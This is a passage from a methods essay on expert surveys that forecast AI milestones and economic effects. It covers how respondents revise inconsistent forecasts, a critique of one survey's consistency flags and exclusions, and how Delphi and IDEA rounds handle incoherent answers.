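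| Experiment and rule | Conflicts | Left as they were | Gave up the rule | Changed choices to fit the rule | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, six standard rules | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% | 3% |
| Laboratory, six opposite rules | 124 | 33% | 35% | 20% | 11% |
| Online, independence | 471 | 40% | 24% | 31% | 5% |
| Online, opposite of independence | 216 | 41% | 22% | 31% | 6% |

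In the laboratory, subjects who made their answers consistent usually favored a standard rule (79% of the time) and rejected an opposite one (64%). This suggests that many saw their original choices as mistakes. Online, however, people changed their choices to fit an absurd rule as often as a sensible one. Nielsen and Rehbeck point to less attentive participants and a complicated rule, and the difference between the standard and opposite versions of the independence rule was already small in the laboratory. Even so, the online result shows that many apparent corrections in a survey can come from people who would also have changed their answers to fit an absurd rule.

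The online data are also a reason not to equate conforming with insight. Among people with below-average scores on a test of cognitive reflection, 36% changed their choices to fit independence and 17% gave up the rule, compared with 27% and 30% of those with above-average scores.

Benjamin and colleagues gave 596 Cornell students hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, without telling them about any axioms. The choices presented the same investments in different ways, such as a two-stage gamble and its one-stage equivalent. The researchers then showed the students pairs of their choices that should have matched but didn't, mixed with matching pairs as a control. The 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later revised 46.0% of the inconsistent pairs but only 1.9% of the consistent ones.

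By the end of the second session, these students' inconsistencies had fallen from 22.4% of those possible to 8.4%. Circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, had fallen from 38.1% to 5.3%. The revisions didn't make the students noticeably more or less cautious on average, although that estimate is noisy. Some students' choices continued to depend on whether they saw outcomes that could have happened earlier but hadn't, and this kind of inconsistency didn't decline. It should have declined too if the students had been making everything match just to satisfy the researchers.

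### How far this applies to forecasts

Even for gambles, *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) counts only a handful of experiments since 2010 that test whether people violate such axioms by mistake or on purpose. The experiments above all concern choices, which express preferences, whereas forecasts express beliefs. If a person's forecasts break a rule of probability, some coherent set of forecasts will score better whatever happens. The argument for revising is therefore stronger for forecasts than for gambles.

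But the experimenters could make sure that two gambles were equivalent, while HLMI and FAOL are linked only if the respondent reads the definitions in a certain way. AI researchers may accept the rule sooner than undergraduates do, because they know more mathematics, or they may be quicker to dispute the definitions, and the experiments don't show which.

Other findings should carry over more easily. Wanting to follow a rule didn't help people follow it. Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects violated rules 30% of the time when they had accepted them and 24% of the time when they had not, a difference that could be due to chance. An expert who agrees that HLMI includes every occupation may therefore still give FAOL too low a probability.

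People also found some rules much easier to apply than others. Laboratory subjects left 13% of conflicts unresolved when they had chosen differently on two occasions, but 47% when the conflict involved independence, which requires mixing probabilities. By analogy, most experts would probably correct a probability that falls over time, but fewer would fix a mismatch between conditional and unconditional forecasts.

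Fatigue is another reason to ask respondents about only one or two conflicts. Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects left 31% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 40% at the last, though the rise was not statistically significant. In a version with more conflicts per person, the unresolved share rose from 33% to 65%.

### Correction, compliance and second thoughts

A respondent who closes the gap between their HLMI and FAOL forecasts may have noticed that their beliefs conflict and worked out what they think. They may also have guessed that the researcher wants consistent answers, which is a demand effect. Or they may just have typed a different number on seeing the question again, since few people have a precise probability for 2046 in mind.

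Neutral wording reduces the pressure to comply. Nielsen and Rehbeck told subjects only that their choices differed from those the rule implied, and presented no option as the right one. They also used rules the subjects had already accepted, so the subjects were checking their choices against their own earlier judgment instead of an expert's. An AI survey could wait until respondents have made both forecasts to ask whether HLMI includes every occupation, and show them the conflict only after they answer. Asking before the forecasts would reveal the connection between them.

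Benjamin and colleagues also randomized the order of the two answers on the screen. If respondents tend to change whichever answer comes second, a fixed order could determine whether a survey reports HLMI in 2045 or in 2076.

Showing the same screen to people with consistent answers provides a control. The 1.9% revision rate for consistent pairs indicates that the students didn't change answers just because someone asked about them. It is weaker evidence against demand effects, because a student who believed the researchers wanted matching choices would also have kept the consistent pairs and changed the others. Revisions would probably be more common with forecasts, including in the control group, because a respondent can move a probability by a few points but can only keep or reverse a choice between two investments.

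Asking respondents the same question again, without mentioning a conflict, can measure how much answers change without that prompt. Nielsen and Rehbeck object to using this method to find people's real preferences, because nobody can tell whether the first or the second choice is better informed. That doesn't matter for a control group, which is only needed to measure the change.

A full experiment would separate respondents whose answers break the rule from those whose answers obey it, then randomly assign respondents within each group. Everyone would see both of their answers, both definitions and the same four options.

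| Original answers | Version | Added to the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Break the rule | Plain second asking | Nothing |
| Break the rule | Neutral flag | The rule, in its conditional form |
| Break the rule | Pressing flag | The rule, and "We expect most people to change an answer" |
| Obey the rule | Plain second asking | Nothing |
| Obey the rule | Neutral flag | The rule, in its conditional form |
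| Obey the rule, with FAOL above HLMI | Opposite rule | "If machines that can do every occupation can also do every task, HLMI should be at least as likely" |

The definitions don't support the opposite rule, since some tasks may belong to no occupation. The opposite rule therefore serves the same purpose as Nielsen and Rehbeck's absurd rules, although it is more plausible than theirs. Stating it as a condition avoids telling experts something false, and researchers can explain its purpose at the end of the survey.

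Suppose that 8% of inconsistent respondents close the gap when simply asked again and 40% do so after the neutral flag. Stating the rule then accounts for the 32-point difference. Suppose also that 3% of consistent respondents move into line with the opposite rule when simply asked again and 13% do so after reading it. The opposite rule has then raised agreement by 10 points, even though the definitions don't support it. If both groups are equally deferential, up to 10 of the 32 points could be compliance. But inconsistent respondents may be less sure of themselves and therefore more deferential. The pressing flag provides a second check on compliance. If it produces hardly more revisions than the neutral flag, these experts don't yield easily to pressure.

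The revised numbers and the stated reasons can also help show whether respondents rethought the question or only complied with the flag. Someone who rethought it could choose almost any coherent pair of forecasts, while someone who only wants to clear the flag may enter the lowest acceptable figure. If far more respondents enter exactly that minimum after a flag than after simply being asked again, many are probably complying. The survey could also ask for forecasts of both milestones by 2060 again a few weeks later, without a flag. Respondents who contradict themselves again probably changed a number the first time without learning the rule.

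If everyone answered both questions, a survey as large as AI Impacts' 2023 round would probably include about 900 people who give FAOL a much later date, enough for three groups of 300. Groups of that size would give researchers about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 11 or 12 percentage points in the share who revise. The opposite rule needs consistent respondents who put FAOL above HLMI, and nobody knows how many there would be.

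No known AI expert survey has run these comparisons or asked respondents during the questionnaire to resolve a conflict between their forecasts. Survey teams don't always publish every screen of their questionnaires, so an unreported attempt is possible. The closest known case is the follow-up by Karger and colleagues, in which respondents could choose to revise their answers.

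## Contacting respondents after the survey and excluding answers

Researchers can also wait until everyone has answered, check the forecasts, and write to the people whose answers conflict. This way, warnings don't influence the original answers, and the researchers can run checks that need the whole sample, such as comparing one expert with the rest. But they have to decide what to do with conflicts that remain. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) e-mailed experts about conflicts in their answers and then excluded some of the answers that still conflicted. No other AI expert survey is known to have done both.

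The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organizations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public. Respondents forecast outcomes such as GDP growth and labor force participation for 2030 and 2050. For each outcome, they gave an unconditional forecast and a forecast for each of three scenarios, in which AI progress up to the end of 2030 is slow, moderate or rapid. They also gave the probability of each scenario, so the questions overlap by design.

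### The seven checks

Let U be a respondent's unconditional forecast for an outcome, and let S, M and R be their forecasts for the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. All four are medians, or 50th percentiles. The scenario probabilities are pₛ, pₘ and pᵣ, and the weighted average of the scenario forecasts is

W = pₛS + pₘM + pᵣR.

Karger and colleagues call their checks flags and number them from 1 to 7. The names in the table are added here for convenience.

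| Flag | Name | What triggers it | Strict or soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weighted average | abs(U − W) > 5 × abs(U) | Soft, because the forecasts are medians |
| 2 | Range | U < min(S, M, R) or U > max(S, M, R) | Strict |
| 3 | Scenario order | S ≤ M ≤ R does not hold (or S ≥ M ≥ R, where that is the expected order) | Soft |
| 4 | Majority | Faster AI progress moves the outcome in the opposite direction from the one given by more than 85% of participants | Soft |
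| 5 | Two dates | Faster AI progress moves the outcome one way in 2030 and the other way in 2050 | Soft |
| 6 | Bounds | A forecast < L or > H, where L and H are fixed limits for that outcome | Soft |
| 7 | Job shares | Unemployment rate + three job shares > 100% | Strict for the shares themselves, soft for medians |

Karger and colleagues also checked that each person's scenario probabilities added up to 100%, which is a strict rule. They acknowledge that many of the flags are not logical requirements and that reasonable forecasts may trigger them. One aim was to confirm that unusual forecasts were intentional and not typing errors.

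### Why the range check is strict

Let F(x) be the probability a respondent gives to the outcome being at most x, and let Fₛ(x), Fₘ(x) and Fᵣ(x) be the same probability within each scenario. By the weighted-average rule,

F(x) = pₛFₛ(x) + pₘFₘ(x) + pᵣFᵣ(x).

The median here is the smallest x at which the probability reaches 50%. When x is below the lowest of the three scenario medians, all three scenario probabilities are under 50%, so their weighted average F(x) is too. At the highest scenario median, all three probabilities have reached 50%, so F(x) has as well. The overall median therefore lies between the lowest and highest scenario medians, inclusive. The same argument works for any other percentile.

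But the overall median need not equal the weighted average W. Suppose an economist gives slow progress a 40% chance, moderate progress 40% and rapid progress 20%, and is almost certain that growth would be 2%, 2.5% and 20% a year respectively. The chance of growth of 2% or less is about 40%, and the chance of 2.5% or less is about 80%, so the overall median is 2.5%. The weighted average is much higher:

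W = 0.4 × 2% + 0.4 × 2.5% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.8%.

The economist's answers are coherent because 5.8% is their mean forecast and 2.5% is their median. The weighted-average rule holds for probabilities and means, but not for medians. Karger and colleagues justify their use of W with "a mild assumption that mean and median are equal". That assumption isn't mild when one scenario is unlikely but has an extreme outcome, as many people think is true of rapid AI progress.

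The range check is lenient. Suppose a respondent gives slow, moderate and rapid progress probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, and forecasts growth of 2%, 2.5% and 8% in those scenarios. An unconditional forecast of 7% passes, although it would be coherent only if the respondent saw at least a 47% chance of growth of 7% or more under slow progress. Hardly anyone who expects 2% growth in that scenario would believe this. A more sensitive test would use the scenario probabilities, as the weighted-average check is meant to do.

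The range check is also strict only if the scenarios cover every possibility. In the probability question, respondents predicted which scenario a panel of experts would most often choose as the best match for the world at the end of 2030. Ties aside, the panel has to pick one. But the forecasting questions asked respondents to assume a scenario, and each scenario is a long description of what AI can do, from writing novels to unloading dishwashers. A respondent who took this to mean that the whole description comes true might think none of the three will happen. Their unconditional forecast could then fall outside the range without any contradiction.

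### A threshold that almost never applies

When the unconditional forecast U is positive, W meets the printed threshold for the weighted-average check only if it is above 6U or below −4U. The table shows what this requires for some typical forecasts.

| Unconditional forecast | Weighted average needed to trigger the flag |
|---|---|
| GDP growth of 2.5% a year | Above 15% or below −10% |
| Unemployment of 5% | Above 30% |
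| Median household income of $80,000 | Above $480,000 |
| Business and analytical jobs at 21% of the labor force | Above 126%, which is impossible |
| Labor force participation of 60% | Above 360% or below −240%, both impossible |

The flag can't catch an unconditional forecast that is too high unless the weighted average is negative, because the gap between two positive numbers is always smaller than the larger one. The 7% growth forecast above would pass easily, since its weighted average is about 2.4% and the gap would have to exceed 35 points. The flag is far too sensitive for forecasts close to zero. If someone forecasts zero growth, any nonzero weighted average triggers it.

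The 5-point threshold can even miss forecasts that break the strict rule, which requires an unconditional forecast to fall within the range of the scenario forecasts. If the economist with the 5.8% weighted average had given an unconditional forecast of 1%, that would be impossible, because their lowest scenario forecast is 2%. But 1% is only 4.8 points below the weighted average, so only the range check would catch the error.

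The factor of 5 could be a misprint, perhaps for 5%. At 60% participation, a 5% threshold would flag gaps of more than 3 points, which seems more useful, but it would also flag many coherent people. In the detailed tables of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists' median forecasts for unemployment in 2050 are 5% unconditionally, 5% under slow progress and 6% under both moderate and rapid progress. Weighted by the economists' average scenario probabilities, the three conditional forecasts average about 5.6%. A 5% threshold would flag someone who gave exactly these answers, even though a coherent person could give them.

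Both circulated versions of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* print the factor as 5, and neither the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago's page for the paper nor the National Bureau of Economic Research's page lists a correction. If the software used the printed threshold, the check did almost nothing. If it used another threshold, readers can't tell which experts received an e-mail because of the check. The published medians are less affected, since Karger and colleagues didn't exclude anyone because of this flag.

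### Adding up jobs

Karger and colleagues' questions define the unemployment rate and the shares of three job categories as percentages of the labor force, so the four numbers can be added together. Adding them would be a mistake if the shares were percentages of people with jobs. In January 2024, the three job categories made up 20.8%, 12.9% and 46.3% of the labor force, and 3.7% were unemployed. These add up to 83.7%, and most of the rest were public-sector and agricultural workers.

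The job figures come from official counts of employees by industry, which count a person with two jobs twice, while the labor force counts each person once. This mismatch would rarely matter, because the total has to rise by about 16 points before it triggers the flag. That margin also makes the check weak, since a respondent could leave only 1% of the labor force for all the country's teachers, soldiers, civil servants and farm workers combined and still pass.

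The forecasts are also medians, and even one person's medians need not add up to 100%. For example, a respondent might consider three futures equally likely, each with a different job category employing nobody and the other two employing half the labor force each. The median for every category is then 50%, so the medians total 150%, even though the shares add up to 100% in each future. Real beliefs are unlikely to look like this, so a total above 100% is still a good reason to ask the respondent about it, but a poor reason to delete their answers.

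All the checks used only medians, although the survey also asked for the 10th and 90th percentiles of the unconditional and rapid forecasts for GDP growth and several other outcomes. Checking these percentiles could have revealed contradictions that the seven flags would miss. Suppose a respondent gives rapid progress a 40% chance and puts the 10th percentile for growth in that scenario at 6%. This implies at least a 36% chance of growth above 6%, since 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. If the same respondent puts the unconditional 90th percentile at 5%, they contradict this by implying only a 10% chance of growth above 5%.

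### Unusual views and pressure to conform

The soft checks can flag careful experts for having an unusual theory. The two-dates check flags answers in which faster AI progress pushes an outcome in opposite directions in 2030 and 2050. Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026) quotes one economist's written explanation that could lead to such answers. The economist argues that AI raises growth most while businesses are adopting it, so growth in 2045–2050 would be lower if most of them had finished adopting it by then. An economist who reasons this way might expect rapid progress to raise growth in 2030 and lower it in 2050.

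Carefully considered forecasts can also fall outside the fixed limits. For GDP growth, these are −2% and 30% a year, and respondents did not see them. Bayesian Investor, a blogger who took part as a superforecaster, no longer has his answers. In a similar survey in February 2026, however, his median forecast for 2030–2050 was growth of 32% a year, with a 10% chance that it would be below 11%. The 32% was not a typing error, since he argues that AI and robots will remove most limits on the supply of labor.

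Some respondents would trigger the bounds check by following the survey's instructions, which told them to enter −100% for GDP growth if they thought the question would become invalid, for example because human economic activity had ceased. An expert who considers this the most likely result of rapid progress would enter −100% for that scenario, far below the −2% limit. If they gave rapid progress a 20% chance and expected 2.5% growth otherwise, their weighted average would be −18%. This would also trigger the weighted-average check, even though these beliefs are consistent with an unconditional median of about 2%.

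The majority check is the most worrying, because it flags people only for disagreeing with others. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute summary of the survey, reports that some respondents thought rapid AI progress could reduce GDP by leading many people to leave the workforce. The check would flag an economist whose median forecast reflected this view if more than 85% of participants expected AI to raise growth.

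Because the e-mails described the relevant check, such an economist could learn that nearly everyone disagreed with them. The 85% would not learn that anyone disagreed, and nobody would ask them to reconsider. Any revisions prompted by this check would therefore tend to make the group look more united. This matters because Karger and colleagues also measure how much experts disagree and why. An expert with no confidence in their own forecast may have good reasons to defer to the majority, but their revised answer then partly repeats other people's.

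The majority check would still catch someone who had confused the slow and rapid boxes if researchers asked these respondents only to confirm which direction they meant, without mentioning anyone else's answer. The researchers could also read respondents' explanations for their forecasts before contacting anyone, since an economist who had explained why AI would lower growth had evidently not mistyped the number.

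### The follow-up e-mails

Karger and colleagues e-mailed the economists, AI experts and superforecasters who had triggered at least one flag. They described the check, listed the person's flagged answers, and encouraged them to review these and revise any that came from a misunderstanding or an input error. They also told respondents that they didn't have to change answers that reflected their true beliefs. Respondents who reported spending substantial time on the review received an extra $50, on top of their hourly pay for the survey.

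The offer rewarded respondents for reviewing their answers, whether or not they changed them. This is better than paying for revisions, which would have encouraged people to change answers they believed. Permission to keep an answer should also have reduced demand effects. However, if respondents kept an answer that failed the range check, Karger and colleagues excluded their forecasts for that outcome and year, although the respondents stayed in the survey. The published description of the e-mails doesn't mention a warning about this exclusion. Someone with a considered reason for their answer, such as thinking that none of the three scenarios would happen, could therefore have followed the instructions and still had those forecasts excluded.

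There may also have been too many checks. With seven flags and 15 outcomes, most of them forecast for two dates, a typical expert could easily trigger several flags. The e-mail would then list strict contradictions alongside forecasts that were only unusual, and a busy expert might treat them all alike. Listing the strict contradictions first, or sending only those, would draw attention to the answers that need it most.

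The survey was open from October 2025 to February 2026, so an expert who answered early and was contacted late might also have revised an answer because of something AI companies released in between. Asking respondents why they changed each answer would separate these updates from corrections of mistakes.

### What changed after revisions and exclusions

Karger and colleagues excluded answers only for failing the range check. If someone's unconditional forecast for an outcome was still outside their scenario range, they removed all of that person's forecasts for the outcome in that year, including every scenario and percentile. They kept the person's forecasts for the other year and for other outcomes. In the charts that show both years, they left out anyone who was missing a forecast for either year.

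The two tables compare the charts before and after the whole process. Each cell gives the original figure, then the final one. "Overall" means the unconditional forecast, and all forecasts are medians.

| GDP growth, % a year | People | 2030 overall | 2030 rapid | 2050 overall | 2050 rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 → 64 | 2.5 → 2.5 | 3.5 → 3.3 | 2.5 → 2.5 | 3.5 → 3.5 |
| AI experts | 52 → 47 | 2.6 → 2.5 | 4.0 → 3.7 | 3.0 → 3.0 | 5.4 → 5.3 |
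| Superforecasters | 38 → 35 | 2.5 → 2.5 | 3.9 → 3.7 | 2.5 → 2.5 | 4.5 → 4.0 |
| Public | 401 → 261 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 3.8 → 3.5 | 3.0 → 2.8 | 5.0 → 4.5 |

| Labor force participation, % | People | 2030 overall | 2030 rapid | 2050 overall | 2050 rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 → 60 | 61.0 → 61.0 | 59.3 → 59.1 | 58.8 → 58.3 | 55.5 → 55.0 |
| AI experts | 52 → 47 | 61.4 → 61.1 | 60.0 → 60.0 | 60.0 → 60.0 | 55.0 → 54.0 |
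| Superforecasters | 38 → 34 | 62.0 → 62.0 | 59.0 → 59.0 | 59.0 → 58.2 | 53.5 → 54.6 |
| Public | 401 → 226 | 62.0 → 62.0 | 60.0 → 60.6 | 60.5 → 60.0 | 57.0 → 57.7 |

The GDP growth charts exclude about 8% of the contacted experts and 35% of the public, and the participation charts exclude 11% and 44%. Karger and colleagues conclude that the process made little difference to the medians, which is true relative to each group's uncertainty. They describe the final growth forecasts as slightly more conservative and the participation forecasts as slightly more extreme. The participation forecasts of the economists and AI experts fit that description, but under rapid progress the superforecasters and the public expected a smaller fall in participation by 2050 than they had before.

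Some changes look larger when compared with the effect that respondents attribute to AI. Before the process, the superforecasters' median for participation in 2050 was 5.5 points lower under rapid progress than overall, and afterward it was 3.6 points lower. The samples are small, and a difference between two medians is only a rough measure of the expected effect. But readers who care mainly about how rapid AI progress would affect employment have some reason to look at both sets of figures.

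The process also meant that different results came from different groups of respondents. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* includes 48 AI experts in its figures for business and analytical jobs in 2030, but only 40 in those for youth unemployment in 2050. In the charts of the labor force by sector, the share labeled "Other" is 100% minus the sum of the medians for the three job categories. Those medians come from three overlapping but different groups, so "Other" is not the median forecast of any one of them.

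The institute's summary gives the original sample sizes, including the 401 members of the public, and doesn't mention the exclusions. Someone who read only the summary would think the public's growth forecasts came from over 50% more people than they did.

### Bias from excluding inconsistent people

Exclusion is harmless if the people who fail the check have much the same beliefs as those who pass. The public's answers offer some evidence on this, because Karger and colleagues did not contact that group after the survey, so only exclusion changed its forecasts. Its median growth forecast for 2050 under rapid progress fell from 5.0% to 4.5%, so the excluded people must have tended to give higher forecasts than those who remained.

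The range check has no tolerance for rounding, so, other things being equal, it is harder on people who expect AI to have little effect. Someone who thinks AI will make no difference might forecast 2.5% growth in all three scenarios but give an unconditional forecast of 2.4%, and would fail by a tenth of a point. Someone who forecasts 2%, 5% and 20% passes with any unconditional forecast between 2% and 20%. The result among the public went the other way, so something else must have outweighed this effect, perhaps hurried respondents who typed large numbers without much thought. A small tolerance would still have been fairer to people who expect little change.

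Exclusion can also discard good answers. If a respondent misread "unconditional" as "without any effect from AI", only their unconditional forecast is wrong, and the three scenario forecasts may still be what they believe. The researchers could have excluded only the unconditional forecast, at least to test whether the results change. To do this, they need to know which answer is mistaken, but if the misreading is obvious, the respondent's written explanation might show them.

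The experts could correct their answers and the public couldn't, so the lower exclusion rate among experts doesn't show that they were more coherent to begin with. The 261 members of the public in the growth chart passed the check without help, so they are probably more careful or more numerate than the original 401. That makes them a less reliable guide to what ordinary Americans expect.

Excluding answers about HLMI and FAOL could remove the finding researchers want to explain. Suppose five people give the following years for a 50% chance of each, and the researchers exclude anyone who dates FAOL after HLMI.

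| Respondent | HLMI | FAOL | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2040 | 2038 | Kept |
| B | 2060 | 2055 | Kept |
| C | 2080 | 2075 | Kept |
| D | 2035 | 2090 | Excluded |
| E | 2045 | 2110 | Excluded |
| Median of all five | 2045 | 2075 | |
| Median of those kept | 2060 | 2055 | |

The median for HLMI moves 15 years later and the median for FAOL moves 20 years earlier, although nobody has changed their mind. The gap disappears because the rule keeps only respondents whose own answers have no gap. If D and E believe that an occupation is more than a bundle of tasks, the researchers have also excluded the only people who could have explained the gap.

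Such a rule might have excluded a third or more of AI Impacts' 2023 respondents, so an analyst would need to publish the results both with and without them. It would also help to compare the excluded and remaining respondents' answers to questions that the rule does not involve, such as when AI will be able to do particular narrow tasks. If the excluded respondents gave much earlier or later dates for those tasks than the others did, the remaining sample would no longer represent the researchers who took the survey.

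### The missing counts

Karger and colleagues don't report how many experts they contacted, how many revised an answer, or how many kept one. Without those numbers, readers can't separate the effect of the e-mails from the effect of the exclusions. For example, the superforecasters' growth forecast for 2050 under rapid progress fell from 4.5% to 4.0%. It may have fallen because several of them lowered their forecasts after an e-mail, or because the three people missing from the final chart had some of the highest forecasts.

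The exclusions show only how many conflicts remained after the follow-up e-mails. Five economists are missing from the final growth chart. If economists had originally failed the range check as often as the public, about 24 of them would have had a conflict, and the e-mails would have resolved about 19 of those. If only six had failed at first, the e-mails would have resolved just one. The published figures fit both cases, so they don't show whether follow-up was very effective or barely worthwhile.

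A third set of medians, calculated after the revisions but before the exclusions, would separate the effects of the two steps. For each flag, the researchers could also report how many people triggered it, how many replied, how many revised their answers and how many kept them, along with the reasons they gave. Publishing these figures would take almost no extra work, because the researchers must already have had both versions of the answers to draw their charts.

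Even complete counts wouldn't show that the e-mails caused the revisions. As with reconciliation, proving that would require a random control group, and the survey had none. The public sample was a good place for one, because about 140 people in it were missing from the final growth chart. The researchers could have told a random half of them about the conflict and asked the other half to review the same answers without mentioning it. With about 70 people in each half, they could probably have detected a difference of about 20 percentage points in the share who resolved the conflict.

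## How Delphi rounds work and what they do to inconsistency

A Delphi survey lets every participant answer again, whereas the economic survey sent follow-up e-mails only to experts whose answers had triggered a flag. Participants could use the second round to fix a contradiction, but the summary they see between rounds only lets them compare their forecasts with other people's, not check whether their own are consistent with each other.

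### The procedure

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, developed Delphi in the 1950s. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, present it as a way to get the most reliable consensus from a group of experts through repeated questionnaires. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, set out the classical procedure:

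1. The experts name the issues that matter, and a facilitator turns their suggestions into a questionnaire with numerical answers. Most studies skip this step and start with a finished questionnaire.
2. Each expert answers alone and anonymously.
3. The facilitator sends back a summary, usually the median and the two quartiles, which enclose the middle half of the answers.
4. The experts answer again. The facilitator may ask those outside the middle half for their reasons and pass these on without names.
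5. The rounds continue until the answers are stable. The mean or median of the final answers becomes the group's forecast.

A panel's answers are stable when they have stopped changing much, even if the experts still disagree. Rowe and Wright warn against adding rounds to force a consensus when experts have good grounds for their different forecasts. They suggest three rounds, though the evidence is limited. In one experiment they cite, the quality of the estimates rose until the fourth round, while in another, accuracy peaked in the third and then fell. The stopping rule also doesn't check for contradictions, so every member of a stable panel could still be inconsistent.

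*Making a risky decision without data to guide you* (Mukherjee, 2017) recounts Dalkey and Helmer's experiment, in which seven experts, four of them economists, estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut US munitions output to a quarter. Their answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 in the first round and from 167 to 360 by the fifth, while the median rose from 200 to 276. The ratio of the highest answer to the lowest therefore fell from 100 to about 2. Nobody knew the true number, so this convergence doesn't show that the estimates became more accurate.

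### Real-time Delphi and the IDEA protocol

Linstone and Turoff (1975), in *The Delphi Method*, distinguish the conventional paper-and-pencil Delphi from a real-time version, in which a computer compiles the answers. Participants in the real-time version don't have to wait for a team to prepare each summary, but the designers must decide how the exercise will work before it starts. With separate rounds, if most experts gave FAOL a lower probability than HLMI in the first, the team could add a question to the second about whether an occupation is more than a bundle of tasks. A real-time Delphi would need that question from the beginning, but its software could compare each expert's answers as they are entered, like the live warnings described earlier.

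The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a discussion between two private estimates. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues wrote *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* mainly for conservation scientists. Experts first investigate the questions and give their lowest and highest plausible values and a best guess. They then see everyone's answers under code names and discuss them by phone, online or in a workshop. A facilitator might ask what could make the true value unusually high. Afterward, each expert makes a second estimate in private, and the analyst averages these second estimates.

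In IDEA, experts use discussion to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and they don't have to reach a consensus. That makes IDEA better suited than a plain Delphi to addressing the gap between HLMI and FAOL forecasts. An expert who took FAOL to mean adoption by employers could find out that others had not.

Between rounds, the analyst in IDEA also checks for illogical entries, such as a lowest value above the highest, and asks the expert whether they are mistakes. But the check and the graphs each cover one question at a time, so an expert could study the HLMI graph and then the FAOL graph without noticing that their own two answers conflict.

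### Agreement between people and consistency within each person

Delphi reduces disagreement between people. In *Experiments in Group Prediction*, Dalkey (1968) reports that opinions usually converged strongly, with the spread shrinking from round to round. But nothing in the procedure requires one person's answers to be consistent with each other. The invented panel below, whose members forecast both milestones for 2046, shows how much agreement between people can differ from consistency within one person's answers.

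| Expert | HLMI | FAOL | Obeys the entailment rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 35% | Yes |
| B | 45% | 20% | No |
| C | 50% | 15% | No |
| D | 60% | 25% | No |
| E | 70% | 10% | No |
| Median | 50% | 20% | No |

Suppose all five experts adopt the medians in the second round. They now agree completely, and a report could present the result as a consensus. But each of them gives HLMI a 50% chance and FAOL a 20% chance, the same contradiction as the invented respondent from earlier. This includes Expert A, who gave consistent answers before seeing the summary.

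A second round can still help because experts have to reread their answers and may notice a mistyped number. They may also read another expert's reason that applies to their own forecasts. If expert A explains that machines able to do every task could do every occupation, the other four may find the rule more persuasive from a colleague than from a software warning. Questions about the wording can also prompt the facilitator to clarify a definition for the whole panel.

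The same features can do harm, because a well-written but mistaken reason also reaches everyone. Experts who revise one question at a time can also make their own answers conflict, even when the group's medians are in order. Suppose the medians were 50% for HLMI and 60% for FAOL. Expert A might raise HLMI from 30% to 50% after reading a good argument about software, but leave FAOL at 35% because nobody had written anything interesting about it. Putting linked questions on the same page would make this less likely.

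Rules like these matter most when a Delphi asks for probabilities or dates. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) used a Delphi to choose research topics, which experts rated from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility. The rules matter less there because almost any combination of such ratings is coherent.

### When the feedback is incoherent

In the panel above, the medians conflicted because most of the experts' own forecasts did. Feedback can also be incoherent even when every expert is consistent. Suppose three experts each divide 100% probability among three scenarios for AI progress, exactly one of which must happen.

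| Expert | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 70% | 20% | 10% | 100% |
| G | 10% | 70% | 20% | 100% |
| H | 20% | 10% | 70% | 100% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Mean | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 100% |

An expert who moves to the medians, or even halfway to them, breaks the sum rule. If Expert F moved halfway, F's answers would be 45%, 20% and 15%, which total 80%. Software that requires 100% would reject these answers, and F would have to assign the other 20 points without guidance from the summary.

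Medians are safer for ordering rules. If every expert gives FAOL at least as high a probability as HLMI, the FAOL median must be at least as high as the HLMI median. This is because at least half of the experts put HLMI at or above its median, and each of them puts FAOL at least that high. So if the same experts answer both questions and the FAOL median is lower, at least one of them must be inconsistent.

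IDEA can produce another sort of impossible feedback. When experts estimate a quantity, they also state how confident they are that it lies within their range. The analyst then stretches or shrinks each range to a common level of confidence, typically 80% or 90%, so that people can compare them. The new lower limit is

B − (B − L) × S / C,

where B is the best guess, L the lowest value, S the common level and C the expert's own confidence. Suppose an expert's best guess for HLMI is 20 years from now and their lowest value is 5 years, with 50% confidence in the range. At the 80% level, the lower limit becomes 20 − 15 × 1.6 = −4 years, although HLMI has not arrived. Hemming and colleagues cut off such values at a reasonable limit and tell experts to change any range that doesn't reflect their beliefs. For this adjustment, at least, the expert knows that the figure on the graph is partly the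 analyst's.

### Repairing the summary

Returning the group's means to experts is the simplest way to keep a total of 100%. Means also preserve ordering rules, and IDEA already uses them. But one extreme answer can dominate a mean. In an example from Hemming and colleagues' guide, experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on a reef. All but one gave a best guess of 0.50 or less, yet the mean was 10.16. Three experts revised their estimates in the second round, and the mean fell to 0.32. The true value was 0.14. The first-round median would have been no higher than 0.50, so much of the apparent improvement came from correcting an outlier that would have had little effect on the median.

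Probabilities can't exceed 100%, which limits the damage. For rare events the problem remains, as the AI Impacts answers about extinction showed.

Means can also break the weighted-average rule for conditional forecasts. One expert might give undisturbed science a 90% chance, HLMI by 2050 an 80% chance in that case and a 20% chance otherwise, which makes 74% overall. Another might give undisturbed science a 30% chance and HLMI 20% either way, which makes 20% overall. Both are coherent. The mean of their overall forecasts is 47%, but the means of their other answers are 60%, 50% and 20%, and these imply

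0.60 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.38.

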